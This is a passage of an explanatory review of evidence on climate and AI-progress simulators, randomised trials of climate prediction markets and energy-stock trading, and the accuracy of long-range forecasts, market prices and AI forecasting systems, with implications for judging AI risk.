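They could also come from the discussion. World Climate players spend most of the session talking to one another, and a quarter of the people interviewed for the 2026 study said that social interaction had influenced what they learned or planned to do. A lecture followed by a good discussion might work just as well. To find out, researchers would need to have some groups discuss the same projections without being able to change them. The World Climate study lists a comparison with conventional teaching as a possible next step. *Designing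 for impact* (Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman, 2026) also leaves for future research how a simulator's model, interface and facilitated session each contribute to learning and action.

The people who evaluate these simulators tend to be the people who build them. Climate Interactive's *Peer-Reviewed Research & Publications* lists the World Climate and 2026 En-ROADS evaluations as work by its own staff. The World Climate team took precautions, such as publishing its data and using a strict threshold for statistical significance because it ran 104 tests. But the threshold protects only against chance findings, and an independent team might have included a comparison group or asked less favorable questions.

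Seven years after the World Climate study, tens of thousands of people had played the game, but Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) noted that little was known about whether the gains last or lead to action.

### Maps that reduced concern

Showing people a projection can make them less worried. In a survey experiment published in 2024, Matto Mildenberger and colleagues showed some residents of the San Francisco Bay Area a map of projected flooding from sea-level rise. Governments and campaigners often use such maps to warn coastal residents. Those who saw the map were less concerned about sea-level rise than those who did not, even if their own homes were in the projected flood zone. Information about how flooding would disrupt traffic increased concern.

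One possible reason is that a map shows where the water stops, which may relieve someone who had vaguely imagined the whole coast under water. Traffic also affects people whose homes stay dry. This would not fully explain why concern fell among people inside the flood zone, though they may have found the projected flooding too distant to worry about.

An accurate map should reassure a resident who overestimates the danger to her home, but a fall in concern is hard to justify in someone whose home is likely to flood. The result also conflicts with the World Climate and En-ROADS studies, where concern generally rose. The map experiment is better evidence about cause and effect because it had a comparison group and those studies did not. But its participants looked at a projection without a facilitator or a group, and had no policies to change. Perhaps the rest of a World Climate session matters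 more than the projection.

### Interactive models of AI progress

Several groups have published simulators of AI progress that anyone can use online. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released one in December 2025 that estimates when AI will reach milestones such as automating all coding work. Users can change its assumptions about how quickly the length of tasks AI can do is growing, how long those tasks must be before AI can automate coding, and how much AI speeds up its own development.

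A simplified calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose AI systems can now do coding tasks that take a person eight hours, and will automate coding once they can do much longer ones. The table shows how many years automation would take under different assumptions about how quickly task length doubles.

| Time for task length to double | Until tasks of one working year | Until tasks of 100 working years |
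|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 7 months | 4.6 years | 8.5 years |
| 7 months at first, then 10% less each time | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |

In the last row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so even an infinite number of doublings would fit into 70 months, and AI would meet any requirement within six years. Changing this one input from "constant" to "10% less each time" therefore largely determines the answer. The AI Futures Project's own estimates also changed. When it released its new model, it forecast automated coding roughly three years later than in its previous model, mainly because it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was automated.

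The takeoff-speeds calculator, based on a 2023 report by Tom Davidson, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. An important input is how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) the second kind of AI needs than the first. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the transition takes four years for a 10,000-fold gap and two years for a 100-fold gap. In the full model, AI also speeds up its own progress, which shortens the transition.

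GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, models how automation affects the economy. Users can vary how much compute it takes to automate all tasks, how easily the output of one task can replace that of another, and how investors behave. The model then projects economic growth, wages and investment in AI. If AI automates 90% of tasks and all human workers move to the remaining 10%, output can rise at most tenfold when every task is essential, because the human tasks limit total output. If more automated output can replace the output of the human tasks, that limit disappears.

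Users could learn from these models which assumptions matter most, and two people who disagree about AI could use them to find exactly where they disagree. But the models have much less evidence behind them than the climate simulators. C-ROADS was compared with climate records going back to 1850 and with larger climate models, whereas no comparable record exists of AI systems automating research or most of the economy. Users may also leave most inputs at their default values and treat the resulting date as a finding.

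No published study appears to have tested how using any of these AI models changes people's beliefs. The climate studies are a poor guide because their participants worked in groups with a facilitator for an hour or more, while people will often use an AI model alone on a web page. They might become more worried, as World Climate players did, or less worried, as the residents who saw the flood maps did. They might also become less certain when they see how much changing a single input moves the date.

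## Randomised trials of prediction markets and trading

People who never trade in a prediction market can still benefit from reading its prices. Betting may also affect the people who bet. For example, someone with money on whether California will have more than 5,500 wildfires by early August has a reason to look up how many it had last year. Researchers have run randomised trials to test whether betting and trading change what people know about climate change, how concerned they are about it and which policies they support.

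### Betting on the climate

Cerf, Matz and MacIver (2023), in *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming*, ran two trials of a climate prediction market. They reasoned that denying climate change has no short-term consequences for most people, and that people might reconsider if wrong predictions cost them money. Each bet in a market is settled by a source named in advance, such as the state's count of wildfires, so a loser cannot easily dismiss the result as partisan.

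The first trial took place in the autumn of 2018 with 143 Americans, about half of whom did not believe the world was warming. The researchers gave 70 of them, chosen at random, $20 each to bet with over nine weeks. The other 73 did nothing. A bet took effect only when two participants disagreed, so someone who offered 60 cents that an event would happen needed another person to put up 40 cents that it would not.

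Betting made no difference to average concern about climate change. Bettors who won more bets became more concerned, but only by about 0.007 points per win on a seven-point scale. This finding was exploratory and correlational, and people who followed climate news closely might have both won more bets and become more worried. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect, and the believers were already near the top of the scale, so their concern had little room to rise.

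For the second trial, in the summer of 2022, Cerf and colleagues recruited 1,005 Americans and left out anyone whose concern was already at or next to the maximum. Each participant again received $20. Every day for 35 days, they got an email about a new question and could bet up to a dollar on it. One group bet on climate questions and the other on sports and entertainment, so both experienced winning and losing money. The table shows how the climate group differed from the sports group afterwards.

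| Outcome | Difference | In SDs | A median person moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (seven-point scale) | 0.12 points | 0.08 | 53rd percentile |
| Policy support (seven-point scale) | 0.13 points | 0.09 | 54th percentile |
| Knowledge | 1.6 more correct answers | 0.52 | 70th percentile |

The knowledge questions covered topics such as how much of the heat from global warming the oceans have absorbed. Demand effects (participants giving the answers they think researchers want) can't explain the gain in knowledge, but they could explain the changes in concern and support, because the climate group had received climate questions from the researchers every day for five weeks before giving their opinions. The result for policy support was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed, without adjusting for characteristics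 such as age and income.

### The people who stopped betting

The results of the second trial come from only 664 of the 1,005 participants. Cerf and colleagues left out everyone who placed fewer than 15 bets, wagered less than $10 or skipped the final survey.

Random assignment made the original groups of 524 and 481 people comparable, but not the 356 and 308 who remained, because people decided whether to keep betting after they knew which market they were in. Sceptics irritated by the climate questions might have quit, while similar sceptics kept betting on baseball. The remaining climate bettors would then have been unusually open to persuasion. The analysis adjusts for how concerned people were at the start, but cannot account for how ready they were to change their minds.

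Dropout rates were similar in the two groups (32% and 36%), but the people who left may still have differed between groups. The whole difference in concern would disappear if about 43 of the 168 people who left the climate group had ended up one point less concerned than the sports bettors. That would be a big change in a lot of people, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But if the people who left were unaffected, the average effect on everyone assigned to the climate market would be about 0.05 SD for concern and 0.35 SD for knowledge. The researchers could have avoided the problem by surveying all 1,005 people at the end, whether or not they had kept betting, and comparing them by assigned market.

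### Trading energy stocks

In *Seeing Green*, a working paper, Hanlon, Jha and colleagues (2026) describe a larger trial that did compare people this way. In the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, they recruited 3,806 American adults and randomly chose 2,406 of them to trade energy stocks for six weeks. Each trader began with three holdings, all in renewable energy (mainly solar companies) or all in fossil fuels (such as ExxonMobil). About four-fifths of the traders had real portfolios worth $50 or $100 and received their final value. The rest traded $100 of fantasy money, although the researchers promised to pay one of them in real money. After three weeks, all traders could trade both kinds of stock.

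A share's price depends on expected profits, which climate policy affects along with much else, whereas a prediction market contract settles on the answer to a question such as how many wildfires there will be. The trial therefore tests whether a financial interest in the energy industry changes people's opinions, which is related, but not identical, to the idea behind a climate prediction market.

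The researchers tried to hide the connection between the trading and the opinions they measured. They asked about climate change in separate, anonymous surveys with a different layout. When they asked the traders what the study might teach researchers, most said it was about investing, and only 13 mentioned the environment or climate change. The analysis included the 16% of invited people who never traded, and 94% of all participants completed the survey at seven weeks.

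The main outcome was an index that combined nine measures of climate beliefs, policy support and behavior. The table shows how many standard deviations higher each group of traders scored than people who did not trade.

| Group | Three weeks | Seven weeks | Eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traders | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.035 |
| Real money | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| Fantasy money | −0.002 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
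| Real money, began with renewables | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| Real money, began with fossil fuels | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.051 |

The effect at seven weeks would move a person at the median to about the 53rd percentile. Hanlon and colleagues compare it with another team's test of the ten most-cited climate messages, which shifted opinions by 0.03 to 0.07 SD when measured immediately after reading. Six weeks of trading therefore had about the same effect as reading a short message, at far greater expense, although the effect of trading may last longer. At eight months, the 95% confidence interval for the real-money traders runs from just below zero to about 0.08 SD, so the effect could have vanished or lasted in full.

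After registering their plan, the researchers added questions to the index about whether climate change influences where people live, work and invest, which makes the effect look somewhat larger. The answers about investing changed most, as might be expected of people who had just spent six weeks choosing energy stocks. With the index as originally registered, the effects for all traders fall to 0.027 SD at three weeks and 0.051 SD at seven.

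Real money seemed to increase the effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. At seven weeks the effect was twice as large with real money as with fantasy money, but the difference was significant only at a lenient threshold. Hanlon and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which makes a difference in the predicted direction easier to find. Portfolio size made little difference. Traders with $100 changed slightly more than traders with $50 at seven weeks and slightly less at three weeks and eight months.

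The comparison between renewable and fossil-fuel stocks tests whether people adopt opinions that suit their investments. The fossil-fuel traders became more supportive of climate policy, even though someone who owns ExxonMobil shares may lose money if the government restricts oil. But they had little money at stake, and from the fourth week they could sell their oil shares.

Trading also affected donations. In the surveys, participants said how they would divide a possible $50 prize between themselves and several charities, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's choice. At seven weeks, about 41% of real-money traders gave something to the Environmental Defense Fund, compared with 38% of people who did not trade. But because nearly 3,600 people took the survey, giving away the full $50 cost each person only about 1.4 cents on average. Trading had no detectable effect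 on everyday intentions such as eating less meat, or on how highly people ranked climate change among political priorities.

### Evidence that the traders learned

Hanlon and colleagues think traders became more supportive because they learned about the energy industry. At seven weeks, the real-money traders got more of their news from financial outlets (by 0.10 SD) and less from social media (by 0.14 SD) than people who did not trade. They were also better at estimating energy companies' emissions to the right order of magnitude (by 0.19 SD), and they kept part of this advantage eight months later, when their news habits had returned to normal. Trading changed opinions most among people who started with below-average support for climate action, as one would expect if they had more to learn.

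These findings show that trading taught people something, but not that the learning changed their opinions. The researchers randomly assigned trading but not knowledge, which leaves the same gap as in the As-If Machine trials. People who start with low support also have more room to rise, whatever the cause. Most traders answered the emissions questions at the end of a trading session, while people who did not trade answered them in a general survey. The traders may therefore have been thinking harder about energy companies at the time.

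The results for the fantasy-money traders only partly fit the explanation. They learned less about emissions than the real-money traders did, and their support for climate action rose less, which is consistent with it. But their opinion of the fossil-fuel companies' environmental impact worsened by 0.21 SD, more than twice as much as the real-money traders' opinion did. If thinking worse of these companies leads people to support climate action, the fantasy-money traders' support should have risen more.

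Earlier experiments make it more plausible that trading can change political opinions. In 2019, Moses Shayo and Saumitra Jha, one of the researchers behind *Seeing Green*, reported that Israelis they assigned to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more supportive of the peace process. In Britain, people who traded financial assets before the Brexit referendum became more likely to vote to remain in the European Union.

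### Forecasting tournaments and political moderation

Forecasting tournaments could change people's opinions without money, by making them state their beliefs precisely and then scoring those beliefs. In ordinary debate, someone who says that a policy "might" cause a disaster could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that if the disaster does not happen, they can still say that it almost did or that it eventually will. A forecast of a 70% chance by the end of the year makes both excuses harder to use.

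In a paper published in 2019, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes studied how forecasting tournaments affect political attitudes. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), they propose that people who think critically about their beliefs in order to forecast will become more moderate, and will see their opponents as more moderate too. According to Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts and grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's research, forecasters in a two-year tournament about US domestic events reported more moderate attitudes than people who did not forecast, and attributed more moderate attitudes to the other side.

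The journalist Tim Harford (2018), in his column *Why good forecasters become better people*, takes the paper to suggest that making forecasts regularly may improve a person's character. But unless people were randomly assigned to forecast, the same difference would appear if moderate people were more willing to spend two years putting probabilities on political events.

Moving toward the middle may also make people less accurate if their side of the debate is mostly right. Researchers can score the probabilities that participants give in a tournament to check whether they improve, but they cannot score changes in attitude this way.

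### How betting might change beliefs

Cerf and colleagues began with the idea that betting makes false beliefs expensive, but their own data suggest that this did not happen. In the second trial, conservatives won about as many bets and earned about as much as liberals. The researchers had also set the thresholds for the first questions badly, so almost all of those bets paid out to people who predicted what a climate sceptic would. Concern about climate change rose by about the same amount whether people won or lost. If losing money had changed people's minds, concern should have fallen, or at least risen more among people who lost.

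This is also evidence against feedback as the main cause, at least for concern. So is the stock trial's finding that traders' opinions changed by about the same amount whether their original stocks did well or badly. In the prediction market, people who won more bets gained more knowledge, but they may have won because they had learned more. Neither trial scored people's probabilities the way a forecasting tournament does.

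A neutral judge may make people more willing to accept a result, but neither trial tested this with a comparison group whose bets had no such judge. Opinions can change without one, as they did in the stock trial, where no official source ruled on whether traders were right about the climate.

Attention is the explanation that best fits both trials. People betting on Antarctic sea ice had to think about it, and the betting site often showed them a graph of past figures. Money probably works partly by holding traders' attention. The fantasy-money traders had the same website and company information as the real-money traders, but less reason to read up on the companies. The payments themselves are unlikely to have changed anyone's politics. Hanlon and colleagues point to a recent US experiment in which a basic income of $1,000 a month had no effect on political attitudes.

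If attention is the cause, betting may be unnecessary. To test this, researchers could pay one group to bet on climate questions and another to read the same questions and graphs and take a quiz, with a prize for correct answers. The sports market in the second trial rules out the excitement of betting as an explanation, but it gave people no information about the climate, so it can't show whether betting works better than such a quiz. A project described by the John Templeton Foundation similarly aims to separate the roles of accountability, feedback on performance and contact with opponents' views in a forecasting tournament.

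### What carries over to AI risk

Both trials were about climate change. Their most reliable finding is that people with a stake in a subject learn facts about it, which would probably hold for AI too. An official who had to bet every day on AI developments, such as whether a new model will exceed a given test score by the end of the month, would likely know more about AI after five weeks than a colleague who bet on football.

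It is much less clear whether her view of the long-term risk would change, or in which direction. The bets in the climate market settled within weeks, and Cerf and colleagues acknowledge that some were more about the weather than the climate. Climate science at least provides an accepted account of how warming affects heatwaves and fires. Experts disagree about what a higher test score implies for the chance of a catastrophe decades later, so two officials could win the same bets and draw opposite conclusions. Contracts on the catastrophe itself would avoid this problem but take decades to settle.

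The choice of questions would also matter. After the climate market's first questions paid out to the sceptical side, participants bet more cautiously on later ones, though average concern still rose. In a market on AI, questions only about accidents would direct people's attention to very different facts than questions only about medical breakthroughs. Researchers can treat movement toward the scientific consensus on climate change as an improvement, but there is no comparable consensus on AI. A trial that found a rise in concern about AI would therefore also have to score participants' forecasts to show that their beliefs had become more accurate.

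The stock trial is relevant to AI because many people who make decisions about AI own shares in AI companies. The trial doesn't show that such holdings leave their judgement unharmed, because its fossil-fuel traders held at most $100 worth of shares, for six weeks, in companies they did not work for. An executive whose savings depend on an AI company's share price has far more to lose from regulation, and she can't end the conflict by selling as easily as someone with three stocks on a survey website.

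Organisers would also have to keep people involved. In the climate market, a third of the participants dropped out or bet too little to count, even though the researchers paid them and supplied the money for their bets. Senior officials have less time and would care less about $20. An organisation could require its staff to take part, but those who already think the risk is not worth their attention may be the most likely to ignore the daily question.

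## How accurate long-range forecasts and market prices are

Researchers have scored many thousands of forecasts about the coming weeks and months, but very few that looked ten years ahead or more. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the US funder Open Philanthropy, reports that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge. The data needed to judge the precise ones may be secret or may no longer exist. Partly for these reasons, Open Philanthropy had trouble learning much from a study of such forecasts that it commissioned.

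### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best record of long-range forecasting accuracy comes from a side project of the research behind *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, after a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

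The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The last column shows the score a forecaster would have received by using the actual frequency of change as the probability of change for every question. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so this is a demanding comparison.

| Topic and horizon | Experts on the topic | Other forecasters | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
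| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasters did better at 10 and 25 years on both topics than if they had always predicted the actual frequency, but expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

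Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, also measured the chance that a forecast for an event that happened was higher than a forecast for one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The nuclear experts' score barely fell with distance, from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that the difference arises because building nuclear weapons has well-defined requirements, while borders change for many different local reasons.

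The nuclear result depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power, and it could easily have become one. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if it had, the experts' advantage grew slightly. The advantage shrank but remained when they assumed an arms race that spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

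People also found it hard to extend a risk over time. A 10% risk in each of five successive periods compounds to a total risk of about 41%. Most forecasters who gave a risk of at least 10% for the first five years gave risks for the longer periods that were lower than this arithmetic implied. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, especially at 25 years.

### Forecasts of catastrophes that did not happen

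The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. On average, the nuclear experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years and the others 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had occurred by 2007, the experts' average Brier score over the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are hard to score because luck affects the results. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. Nine times out of ten it does not happen, and a forecaster who said 0% gets a better score than one who correctly said 10%. Researchers can normally correct for luck by averaging scores over many questions, but there are few independent questions about catastrophes, and only one history in which to score them.

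Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it heavily penalizes dismissing something that then happens. A forecaster who gave 1% to an event that occurs gets a penalty of 4.6, twice the penalty for giving 10%. Under the Brier score, the penalties are 0.98 and 0.81. But the logarithmic score does not help identify the better forecaster until the catastrophe happens. The original study was also limited because people could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose 0% or 10%. Of the answers about nuclear weapons and borders, 65% were 0%.

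### Why distant prices drift toward 50 cents

Market prices have another problem over long periods, because traders have to tie up money. Suppose a contract pays 1 dollar if an AI system causes a major blackout within 20 years, and the exchange pays no interest on a trader's stake. A trader thinks a blackout like this is 10% likely, is indifferent to risk and wants a return of 5% a year.

To a trader who discounts at 5% a year, a dollar paid in 20 years is worth 1/1.05²⁰ dollars today, or about 38 cents. If she thinks a "yes" contract has a 10% chance of paying that dollar, she will pay at most 4 cents for it. The "no" contract then has a 90% chance of paying and is worth 34 cents to her. "No" costs 1 dollar minus the price of "yes", so she buys it only if "yes" costs more than 66 cents. If "yes" costs between 4 and 66 cents, she buys neither, even if she is certain that the price doesn't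 match the probability.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the general rule. If a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to *β* dollars by the time the contract settles, a trader with belief *q* stays out whenever

1 − (1 − *p*)*β* < *q* < *pβ*

where *p* is the price. The range widens with time until even people who are certain of the outcome will not trade. The table applies the rule to them, at 5% a year.

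| Years until the contract settles | Lowest "yes" price at which someone certain of "no" will bet | Highest "yes" price that someone certain of "yes" will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cents | 95 cents |
| 5 | 22 cents | 78 cents |
| 10 | 39 cents | 61 cents |
| 20 | 62 cents | 38 cents |

If everyone agrees that an event is nearly impossible, nobody will bet against it at 2 cents when the contract has five years to run. A buyer of "yes" must offer at least 22 cents to attract a seller. A year before settlement, 5 cents is enough. The price can therefore fall a long way without any news about the event. For a likely event, the price starts too low and rises. When settlement is more than about 14 years away, the two sides won't trade at any price, because each values a guaranteed dollar at settlement at less than 50 cents today and at least one of them has to stake 50 cents or more.

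The model is too simple because it leaves out traders' ability to sell before a contract settles. Someone might buy at 10 cents in the hope of selling at 15 next year. That is a bet on what other traders will think, and an official may then learn little about the event from the price.

### How accurate distant prices have been

Page and Clemen tested their theory on 1,787 markets from Intrade, a now-closed exchange. When contracts traded at 20 cents, the event happened 15.3% of the time, and when they traded at 80 cents, it happened 87.4% of the time. Prices in political markets were less accurate, with events happening 10.9% of the time at 20 cents and 92.8% of the time at 80 cents. Prices were further off when more than 100 days remained, as the theory predicts.

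A trader could have profited from this error by simply buying above 50 cents and selling below it. This rule earned an average of 9.55% on the later half of the markets, but the profit disappeared for a trader who discounted at 25% a year. This may be why the error persisted, although few people require a return that high from an ordinary investment.

The data also conflict with the theory's prediction that nobody motivated only by profit will trade at extreme prices when a market has a year or more to run. People did trade at those prices, and prices near 0 and 1 dollar were fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. They also acknowledge that prices could become more accurate near a market's end just because people have more information by then. Other studies have had mixed results. Le cites one that found US election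 markets reasonably calibrated except at extreme probabilities.

The longest Intrade market in the data ran for less than two years, so the evidence shows only that errors grow over months. The claim that they become much worse over decades depends on the model.

### Exchanges that pay interest

An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes. Intrade did so for balances above $20,000, but its distant prices were still biased. Page and Clemen point out that a skilled trader who earns 2% per trade could make about 10% in five trades, so she would not lock up her money to earn a bank's interest rate.

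Kalshi and Polymarket, today's largest exchanges, both offer returns on some long-running bets. Kalshi began paying interest on both cash and open positions in 2024, at a variable rate that started at around 4%. Polymarket pays rewards on selected long-running markets. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a post from the forecasting group Sentinel, mentions a 4% rate on bets about the 2028 US presidential election. Both exchanges can change their rates.

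In the 20-year example, suppose the exchange pays 4% of the stake each year and the trader invests those payments at 5%. She now buys "yes" below about 7.5 cents and "no" when "yes" costs more than about 32 cents. The range of prices at which she doesn't trade is much narrower than before, but it still includes 25 cents for an event she thinks is 10% likely. If the exchange paid 5%, the range would disappear. She would also have to trust the exchange to survive and keep paying for 20 years.

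### Why extinction contracts cannot work

Interest doesn't help with a contract on human extinction, because if extinction happens, nobody is left to pay the winner or spend the money. A "yes" contract is therefore worth nothing to a buyer who wants to be paid, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%. Someone who bets on "no" and is wrong won't be alive to bear the loss. A reader's comment on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* notes that people reason this way even in play-money games, where they treat betting against extinction as free points.

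Contracts on smaller catastrophes can pay out, but their prices can still leave out the risk of extinction. For example, a contract on whether the world's population will fall by 10% before 2100 would pay after a terrible pandemic, but not if AI killed everyone. A trader who thinks extinction is the most likely way for the population to fall has no reason to include that risk in the price she will pay.

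Another approach is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017, Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. If humans are still alive at the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, which would be a real return of about 5.5% a year.

The terms are weak evidence of the probability of extinction, though. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation would do better to take out a loan, since the bank couldn't collect its debts after extinction either. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to keep enough money to repay him.

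### Scoring a forecast before the answer is known

Researchers have proposed several ways to reward good forecasts when nobody can wait for the outcome.

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and organisers score them by how close they come. If forecasters expect the other group to aim for accuracy, their best strategy is usually to do the same. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported testing the method on questions whose answers were known soon afterwards. People scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both did better than a comparison group.

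That is encouraging, but the test could not show whether the method works over decades. Forecasters have learned from experience which kinds of reasoning work on short-run questions, and they know others have too. On questions about extinction, two groups could agree closely because they share a mistake. The method also discourages forecasters from using information they know the other group lacks.

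Self-resolving markets use a similar idea. In a 2023 design by Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen, people make predictions in turn, and the market may close at random after each one. When it closes, it pays most participants according to how well their predictions match the final one, which should contain the most information because the last person has seen all the others. The researchers proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof does not show that real traders would settle on honesty instead of following one another.

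A third approach breaks a distant question into a tree of questions that resolve sooner. Suppose an official sees a 10% chance of a catastrophic AI attack by 2050 and a 20% chance that an AI system will damage a power grid by 2028. If the grid damage happens, she would raise her 2050 estimate to 30%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. By 2029 she will know whether the damage happened, and organisers can score her forecast about the grid.

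In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, tested a way of finding such questions. It interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, the new questions that would resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, measured by how much the superforecasters expected to change their minds. Nobody can yet check whether those changes would make them more accurate, and scoring the short-run forecast does not test the 30% and 5% in the official's tree.

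*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes combining several of these methods on a worldwide forecasting platform that would also adjust rewards in stages as new evidence arrives. The platform, which is still only a proposal, would label the scores behind these rewards as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The Sentinel post suggests that forecasting becomes difficult after a few years in geopolitics, and perhaps much sooner in AI, which changes much faster than borders do. Forecasts about AI have been scored for only a short time, but some have already had large errors.

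In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts discussed and forecast long-term risks. When the institute scored the short-run questions in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Participants also overestimated progress in some climate technologies.

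The same rapid improvement in language models affected all four AI results, so they are not independent failures. People who did better on the short-run questions did not hold systematically different views about long-run risk. An official therefore can't use these scores to decide whose estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe to trust.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake and overestimated how fast quantitative measures of AI progress would advance. When its forecasters graded their predictions for 2025, they found these measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. For example, the scenario had AI systems scoring 85% on a test of real programming tasks by mid-2025, but the best published result that August was about 75%. If progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace, a milestone expected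 two years after publication would take about three. The grades cover less than a year, and the forecasters had to judge for themselves whether their qualitative predictions had come true.

### Dates for human-level AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people at almost everything, but we can see how much they change. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was roughly 50 years away in 2020. By early 2025 it had moved to about 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. This large change suggests that the 2020 forecasters missed something, though it doesn't prove that later forecasters are right.

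The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts gives much later dates. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Part of the gap with Metaculus comes from the panel's definition, which requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which would repeat the error from 2022.

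The wording of a question can move a forecast date by decades even when the definition hardly changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group was asked the same about every *occupation*, and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

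An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers don't know why the answers differ by 69 years. People who answered about occupations may have been influenced by first considering several specific jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

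The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Some people named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied 34 years. The combined date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, though it had moved only one year between 2016 and 2022. A decision-maker who sees only "2047" could easily mistake it for a stable estimate.

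### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have quickly become better at forecasting. In a three-month Metaculus tournament in 2023, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the human crowd's median forecast, and its results did not differ significantly from answering 50% to every question. Two years later, a system from the startup Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of most human entrants. That contest had about 60 questions on events over a single summer.

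The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a larger comparison that tests models on questions about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, it reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. If the trend continued, the best models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In February 2026, Forethought described current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, but warned that their calibration was inconsistent and that they often failed to recognise when a question was unlike anything in their training data.

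This warning matters most for long-term risk. A model can base a forecast of next month's inflation on hundreds of earlier months, but it has no similar record for an unprecedented AI catastrophe. The scored comparisons also mostly cover weeks or months, so they can't show whether AI systems share the nuclear experts' ability to forecast 25 years ahead.

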